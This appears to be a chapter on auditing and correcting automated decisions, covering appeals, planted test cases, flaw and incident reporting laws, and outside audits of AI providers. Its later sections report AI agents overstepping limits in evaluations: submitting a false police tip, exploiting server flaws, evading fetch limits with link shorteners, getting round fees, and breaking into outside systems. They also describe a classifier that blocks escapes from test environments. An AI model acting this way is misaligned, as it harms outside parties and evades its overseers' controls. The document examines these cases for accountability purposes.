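An organisation can find out what its appeals miss by checking decisions that nobody appealed. Suppose the bank refuses 10,000 applicants in a year. Of these, 200 appeal and reviewers reverse 120 of the refusals. The bank then audits a random sample of the other 9,800 and finds that 5% were wrong, which implies 490 wrong refusals. Appeals corrected this share of the known errors:

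120 / (120 + 490) = 20%

The bank might have reported that it reversed 60% of appealed refusals. Two invented competitors show that this percentage means little on its own, even though it may suggest that the bank takes complaints seriously.

| | Appealed, of 10,000 refusals | Reversed | Reversal rate | Wrong refusals nobody appealed | Share of known errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank | 200 | 120 | 60% | 490 | 20% |
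| Competitor A | 200 | 120 | 60% | 49 | 71% |
| Competitor B | 2,000 | 600 | 30% | 80 | 88% |

The bank and competitor A have identical appeal figures, but the bank leaves ten times as many errors uncorrected. Competitor B makes appealing so easy that people with doubtful cases also try, so its reversal rate is half theirs, yet it corrects the largest share of its errors. A low appeal rate can mean that decisions are good or that applicants have given up. A high reversal rate can come from careless first decisions, late paperwork or a process so tiring that only people with overwhelming evidence finish it. Managers can also lower the reversal rate by telling reviewers to uphold more of the original decisions.

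The 490 is only an estimate. If the bank audited 400 refusals and found 20 wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 7.6%, and appeals would have corrected between 14% and 28% of the errors. A larger sample would narrow both ranges. The calculation also assumes that reviewers decided all 200 appeals correctly, so the audit should include some of those appeals too.

Auditors, like reviewers, may defer to the bank's decision, so they shouldn't know what it was. The files they check should include approvals, so that they can't guess. They should also contact some of the applicants, because the file may be wrong. Asking those applicants whether they had noticed a mistake, and why they didn't appeal, would show the bank whether to rewrite its letters or extend its deadline. Small groups of applicants need separate samples.

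The 20 people whose refusals turn out to be wrong should get a new decision without having to appeal.

### Planting errors for reviewers to find

An audit can't show whether reviewers would have caught the 490 errors if the applicants had appealed. To test this, the bank can put cases with known answers into the appeal queue. Airport security does the same with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

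Suppose the bank plants 50 appeals against wrong refusals and 50 against correct ones. Reviewers reverse 30 of the wrong refusals and 5 of the correct ones, so they catch 60% of the errors and wrongly reverse 10% of the correct refusals. The bank needs to measure wrongful reversals too, because a reviewer who reversed every refusal would catch all the errors.

The bank can use the same cases to test whether the model's recommendation sways its reviewers, by hiding the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases. If reviewers reverse 20 of 25 wrong refusals when they can't see the recommendation but only 10 of 25 when they can, the bank should stop showing it to them at the start of a review. That difference is much better evidence of rubber-stamping than a high share of upheld decisions, which might only mean that the model is usually right.

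Planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the audit is a good source of realistic examples. If the planted errors are too obvious, or reviewers learn to recognise them, the results will make the appeal process look more effective than it is. The bank should tell reviewers that it plants errors, but not in which cases, and should run few enough tests that real applicants don't wait longer.

### The Contestability Assessment Scale

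Audits and planted errors take months. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, offer something quicker, a questionnaire that gives a system a score from 0 to 1. It covers eight properties:

| Property | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 |
| Traceability (logs) | 0.12 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 |
| Adaptivity (whether feedback changes the system) | 0.10 |
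| Auditing | 0.10 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 |
| Quality of explanations, as users rate it | 0.07 |

The assessor divides the points for each property by the maximum, multiplies by the property's weight, and adds up the results. For example, a system with 7 of the 10 points for traceability, which has a weight of 0.12, gets 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.084 toward its total.

The weights produce odd results. A system that lets nobody contest anything gets zero for openness and for ease, but it can still score 0.81 with full marks on everything else. In one of the paper's examples, a bank's loan software that allows appeals scores 0.44. Replacing an approximate explanation with a model that is explainable by design adds 0.15, more than the 0.12 for opening a closed system to every user.

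Even the 0.44 is doubtful, because the figures listed for that loan system add up to 0.513. Those for its two improved versions add up to 0.801 and 0.96, but the paper gives 0.62 and 0.85. The loan system also gets full marks for safeguards, which the paper's main text defines as a guarantee against retaliation, although the system has no such guarantee. The questionnaire defines safeguards differently, as protection against harmful decisions.

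More seriously, the score describes features rather than results. The paper's formal definition of contestability includes how often each group's challenges succeed, but the questionnaire doesn't cover this. Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the scale relies on subjective judgments and may not suit every field. An organisation that assesses itself also has an obvious interest in a high score.

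The questions are more useful than the total score. Ten of them cover how easy it is to contest a decision, including whether an appeal is free, has a timetable and is available in several languages. The bank could answer these ten in an afternoon. One question is whether users can see statistics on past appeals, and the bank would get that point for publishing the statistics even if every appeal had failed.

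## Reporting errors beyond the single case

When a reviewer upholds a complaint, the person who complained gets a new decision, but other people with the same problem keep their old ones, as happened with Robodebt. To correct those decisions too, an organisation has to treat the complaint as evidence about its system and look for the other cases.

### One coat, 780 refunds

The online shop's agent refused the coat customer because her delivery date was blank and it counted the 30 days from her order instead. Suppose she complains in December, and a reviewer sees that she asked on day 27 and upholds her complaint. (The numbers that follow are invented.)

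The reviewer next has to classify the fault. If the courier had mistyped one date, correcting her file would be enough, and if the 30-day limit were unfair, a manager would have to change the policy. Her record suggests a fault that recurs whenever the date is missing. To check, an engineer runs the stored input 20 times as it was and 20 times with the delivery date filled in. The agent refuses most of the time without the date and never with it. That afternoon, before the fault is repaired, staff start taking over every request with a blank date.

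The shop then searches its logs for the cause of the error rather than for similar complaints, because most of the affected customers never complained. Since the shop installed the agent, 3,000 requests have had a blank delivery date. The agent approved 2,100 of them, and the shop can leave those alone. Delivery comes after the order, so counting from the order date can only make a request look too late. The courier has since uploaded most of the missing dates, so the shop can recount the days for the other 900.

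| Refusals with a blank delivery date | Number | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| Request came within 30 days of delivery | 640 | Reverses the refusal |
| Request came later than that | 230 | Lets the refusal stand |
| Delivery date still missing | 30 | Reverses the refusal, because it can't show that the customer was late |

The search may be too narrow, so staff also read 200 of the agent's other 8,000 refusals, chosen at random. Three are wrong, all because one small courier enters the dispatch date as the delivery date. A second search finds 110 wrong refusals involving that courier, which brings the number to reverse to 780. Finding no errors in the sample would have been only mildly reassuring, because a sample of 200 would miss a fault affecting 1% of those 8,000 refusals, or 80 customers, about 13% of the time.

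Each of the 780 gets a message explaining the mistake and reversing the refusal, without having to appeal. Refunding them is harder, because customers normally have to return the goods, and by December some have worn the coat or given it away. The shop allows a new 30 days for returns. If a customer sold a €180 coat for €70 after the refusal, the shop pays her the missing €110. It can't write to people who asked the chatbot whether they were too late, were told yes and never applied, because the log contains no refusal for them, though a notice on the website might reach a few.

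The engineer could fix this by adding a line to the agent's instructions, but the agent might not always follow it. It is safer to change the order system so that it automatically sends any request with no reliable delivery date to a person. The shop also has to find other records that the error affected. Its abuse check counts past refusals, so some of the 780 may now look like customers who make bad claims, and the shop has to recalculate their scores. If an organisation has passed wrong personal data to others, Article 19 of the GDPR requires it to tell each recipient about the correction, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. For example, a bank that had sent the loan applicant's wrong debt figure to a credit bureau would have to tell the bureau.

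Before closing the case, the shop runs each stored input through the repaired system several times. All 780 should now reach a person, while late requests with reliable dates should still be refused. The shop then adds these cases to the tests it runs before every change of model or instructions. After three months without a new refusal of this kind, someone outside the team that built the agent closes the case and tells the customer what her complaint led to.

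The 780 refunds averaged €60 each and cost the shop €46,800. The shop could instead have paid one customer €180 and closed her case, because her right to contest her own refusal would not have obliged it to look for the other 779.

### Flaw reports and incident reports

The shop rents its model from a provider. If the model tends to fill a gap with the nearest available date, other companies that rent it probably have the same problem, and the shop can't repair the model for them. The shop should send the provider a flaw report, which describes a repeatable defect in a system, whether or not the defect has done harm. An incident report describes a specific event, usually one that did harm or could have, and often goes to a public authority.

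An incident report describes a single event, such as "The agent refused a valid refund on 5 April", while a flaw report describes the defect behind it, such as "When the delivery date is blank, this model version usually counts from the order date". A tester who finds the defect before the shop opens has no incident to report, and a customer harmed by it usually can't reproduce it.

People who find flaws in AI systems have had no standard way to report them. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), they usually email the developer and get no reply, or publicly shame it on social media. The article presents a proposal from *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre, Ruth Appel and colleagues. The proposal borrows from software security, where companies have long accepted reports from outsiders and often pay for them.

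Reporting starts with a standard form, whose fields help the developer reproduce a flaw and judge how urgent it is. For the refund agent, a useful report would give the model version, the input with personal details removed, the settings, how many runs went wrong, what the model should have done and whether anyone lost money. Reporters would also follow good-faith rules, such as not harming users and protecting their privacy.

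The report would go to the developer and to a proposed Disclosure Coordination Center, a public clearing house that would list known flaws and what developers had done about them. Longpre and colleagues want such a center because flaws often transfer between systems trained on similar data or built in similar ways. If the date problem appeared in three companies' models, a shop that reported it to one of them would help only that company's customers. However, a public list could tell dishonest people about a flaw before anyone has repaired it. Security researchers usually handle this by giving the developer a fixed period to repair the flaw before they publish it.

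The third part of the proposal is legal protection, or a "safe harbour", for testers who act in good faith. Many providers' terms of use forbid the probing that finds flaws, so a tester risks a lawsuit or a closed account. Someone who depends on that account for work may decide that reporting a wrong date isn't worth the risk.

### What providers have adopted

No large provider appears to have adopted all three parts. According to Stanford HAI, an earlier paper on safe harbours found that none of seven leading developers gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. Since then, a few companies have adopted parts of the idea. Anthropic, for example, has paid outsiders for finding flaws in its AI systems through a programme supported by HackerOne, which runs similar programmes for security bugs.

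In January 2026 HackerOne also published a standard safe harbour for AI research. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that organisations that adopt it promise not to sue good-faith researchers, to exempt them from some terms of service and to support them if a third party makes a claim. The promise covers only systems the organisation owns or controls. If the shop adopted the safe harbour, someone testing the refund agent would be protected against a lawsuit from the shop but not from the provider of the agent's model.

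CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over outside testing. OpenAI selects the outside testers in its network and commissions their work, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year. It also takes applications under a separate programme on safety and misuse. These arrangements can find serious flaws, but the company chooses the testers and largely decides what they examine. The network is unlikely to include a refused customer or a local journalist.

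Even an open programme may reject a report about a wrong answer. In *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2026) study AI vendors' policies on bug bounties and disclosure and describe a first wave of companies adapting them to AI. A provider could use the line quoted in the title to turn away many reports, and could say much the same about made-up facts, which every language model sometimes produces. A useful policy would therefore accept reports of specific, recurring errors, like the blank date, even though nobody can promise a model without errors.

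### What the law makes companies report

Incident reporting is further along, because Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now require it or soon will. The California and New York laws regulate "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while Article 73 covers high-risk systems of any size, such as hiring software.

| | AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
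|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | Death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control over it; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | A critical safety incident, with the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's |
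| Deadline | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The national market surveillance authority | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Status in December 2026 | Probably in force since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

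The date for Article 73 depends on the same reading of the AI Act's postponement as the date for the right to an explanation, with the same doubt about whether any listed system yet counts as high-risk. The act requires deployers to tell the provider about serious incidents, but that duty is postponed until December 2027. Until then, a provider could have to report an incident that the deployer has no duty to tell it about. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

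New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the law before those amendments, when the two states still defined harm differently. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's shorter reporting deadline survived the amendments, and the law conflicts with the Trump administration's push for a single federal standard. The new office may also accept reporting under federal rules instead, so New York's version could matter less than it appears to.

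Members of the public can report too, in principle. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* lists what a report must contain: the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. An outsider could supply the date and a description, but the reasons may depend on records that only the developer has. If the developer doesn't report something it should have, the attorney general can take action, but the person harmed can't sue under the RAISE Act, as the risk and insurance publisher IRMI points out.

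None of the three laws requires a company to tell the people affected. California exempts incident reports from public records requests and gives legislators and the governor only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. Confidentiality rules also cover what European authorities receive. Secrecy makes companies more willing to report embarrassing details, but a victim who doesn't know a report exists can't point out errors in it.

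Most errors in this field fall below every reporting threshold. In the two American states, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from one incident. The student's missed grant deadline, the 780 refunds and ChatGPT's invention of a murder conviction for Arve Hjalmar Holmen are far below these levels, and none involves a system on the AI Act's high-risk list. Robodebt's unlawful debts did exceed a billion American dollars, but the program that calculated them divided income by 26 and was not a frontier model.

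The loan applicant is a closer case in Europe, where credit scoring is on the list. A model that refused people because of their ethnicity would breach a law protecting fundamental rights. A fault that caused closed loans to be counted might also qualify as a "serious incident", since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU and the GDPR requires accurate data. A bank would surely argue that a wrong entry in a file isn't serious enough, and it might be right about one file, but its argument would be weaker if the fault affected ten thousand.

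Public databases collect some of the incidents the laws leave out. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a volunteer-supported archive, and the OECD runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the news. Both are useful for checking whether a similar incident has happened before. But they depend heavily on press coverage, so a chatbot that insults a celebrity is much more likely to appear than a mistaken refusal sent in an ordinary letter. For the same reason, their yearly totals don't measure error rates.

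### The Philadelphia tip

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia's police collect tips about unsolved killings. Claude filled in the tip form and submitted it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact fields blank.

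The site automatically marked the tip as spam, and no detective received it. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic didn't find out about the tip until 28 September. The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), though Landymore gives the date as 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

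They described it as two months, but 81 days passed between the tip and the notice. For the first 72, nobody knew there was anything to report. The police had the tip in their records the whole time and found it as soon as Anthropic told them. Until then it was an anonymous message in a spam folder, with nothing to show that a machine had written it. The police, the victim's family and anyone who happened to match "the description" could not contest an error they didn't know about.

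A reporting law would not have helped much. The tip injured nobody, and Haiku 4.5 is a small model that may not count as a frontier model. If the tip had been reportable, the deadline would have been 13 October in California and 1 October in New York, because both periods start when the developer finds out. Such deadlines can shorten the nine days between discovery and notice, but not the 72 days before discovery. They may also give a company a slight reason not to look hard for errors.

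Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, sorts incidents into four categories. Cases like this one fall under sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted on real websites. The other three categories are running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, getting round a token or fee to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on what Claude could fetch. Anthropic said that the cases had minimal real-world impact and that it had notified each government agency involved. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Philadelphia police officials have also met Anthropic representatives (*AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*,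 2026).

"Minimal" is a fair description for a tip that went to spam. But the spam filter belonged to the police, and it may have caught the message only because the contact fields were blank. With an invented name and phone number, the same tip might have taken up a day of a detective's time or put an innocent person under suspicion.

Anthropic had already been searching its logs that summer for a different problem. On 30 July it disclosed that some of its models had gained access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had reviewed more than 141,000 such tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and the two affected organisations it could reach had not detected the activity. A review of cybersecurity tests would not have included a model practising everyday tasks on webpages. A search limited to official government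 addresses would also have missed the tip, because the police site's address ends in ".com".

A provider could shorten the silent period by keeping a separate list of every form, message or file its agents send to an outside system, and having someone read the list each day. Its agents could also identify themselves to the sites they visit. If they had, the Philadelphia police could have searched their own records for submissions from Anthropic without waiting for the company to find the problem.

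### What an outside auditor needs

The police learned what happened from the company whose model had done it. Anthropic's changing view of the July incidents shows that an outsider needs much more than a published report to dispute such an account.

Virtualization Review (2026) reports that Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. A misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet, and Claude had been told that it was in a simulation. In September Anthropic published an assessment that called Claude's actions misaligned, though narrow in scope. Researchers also reworked one transcript so that it contained stronger signs of a real setting, and Claude Mythos 5 went on the offensive anyway. Anthropic released that transcript so that others could examine it.

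An outsider could not have run that experiment in July. It requires the full transcript, because a summary leaves out the clues the model had about where it was. It also requires access to the same version of the model, with the same tools and safeguard settings as in the test, which the public product does not provide.

Auditors also need to choose which logs they see. Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If an auditor read 3,000 of them at random and found nothing wrong, that would suggest that fewer than about 0.1% had serious problems, but 0.1% could still be as many as 481,000 transcripts. So for rare events the auditor has to test the search, for example by planting 100 transcripts of known misbehaviour and counting how many turn up, and by running searches the company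 didn't think of.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a human. It also describes automated monitoring of recent evaluations, which found misconfigurations that models had used but no resulting compromise of outside systems. A good correction needs this kind of retesting, but the company did it on its own records with its own tools.

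Auditors have to be free to publish what they find, including any errors in the company's account. Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate for eight weeks, with a possible extension. OpenAI brought in METR, Redwood Research and the security company CrowdStrike after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. But both companies arranged these reviews voluntarily, after a public embarrassment.

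Providers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October report, partly because they had asked not to be named and partly because details could expose weaknesses in their systems. Logs of ordinary use contain people's private conversations. A transcript of a successful break-in shows others how to carry out another, and the remaining records would interest competitors.

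These are good reasons for auditors to work on the provider's premises, remove personal details and describe a weakness only after it has been fixed. They don't justify letting the provider choose the transcripts or approve the conclusions. A workable contract might give the provider 30 days to request specific deletions, have an independent party settle disputes, and require the published report to state what kind of material is missing. Under such a contract, an auditor who can't name a police department could still report that a provider took 72 days to discover what its model had sent there.
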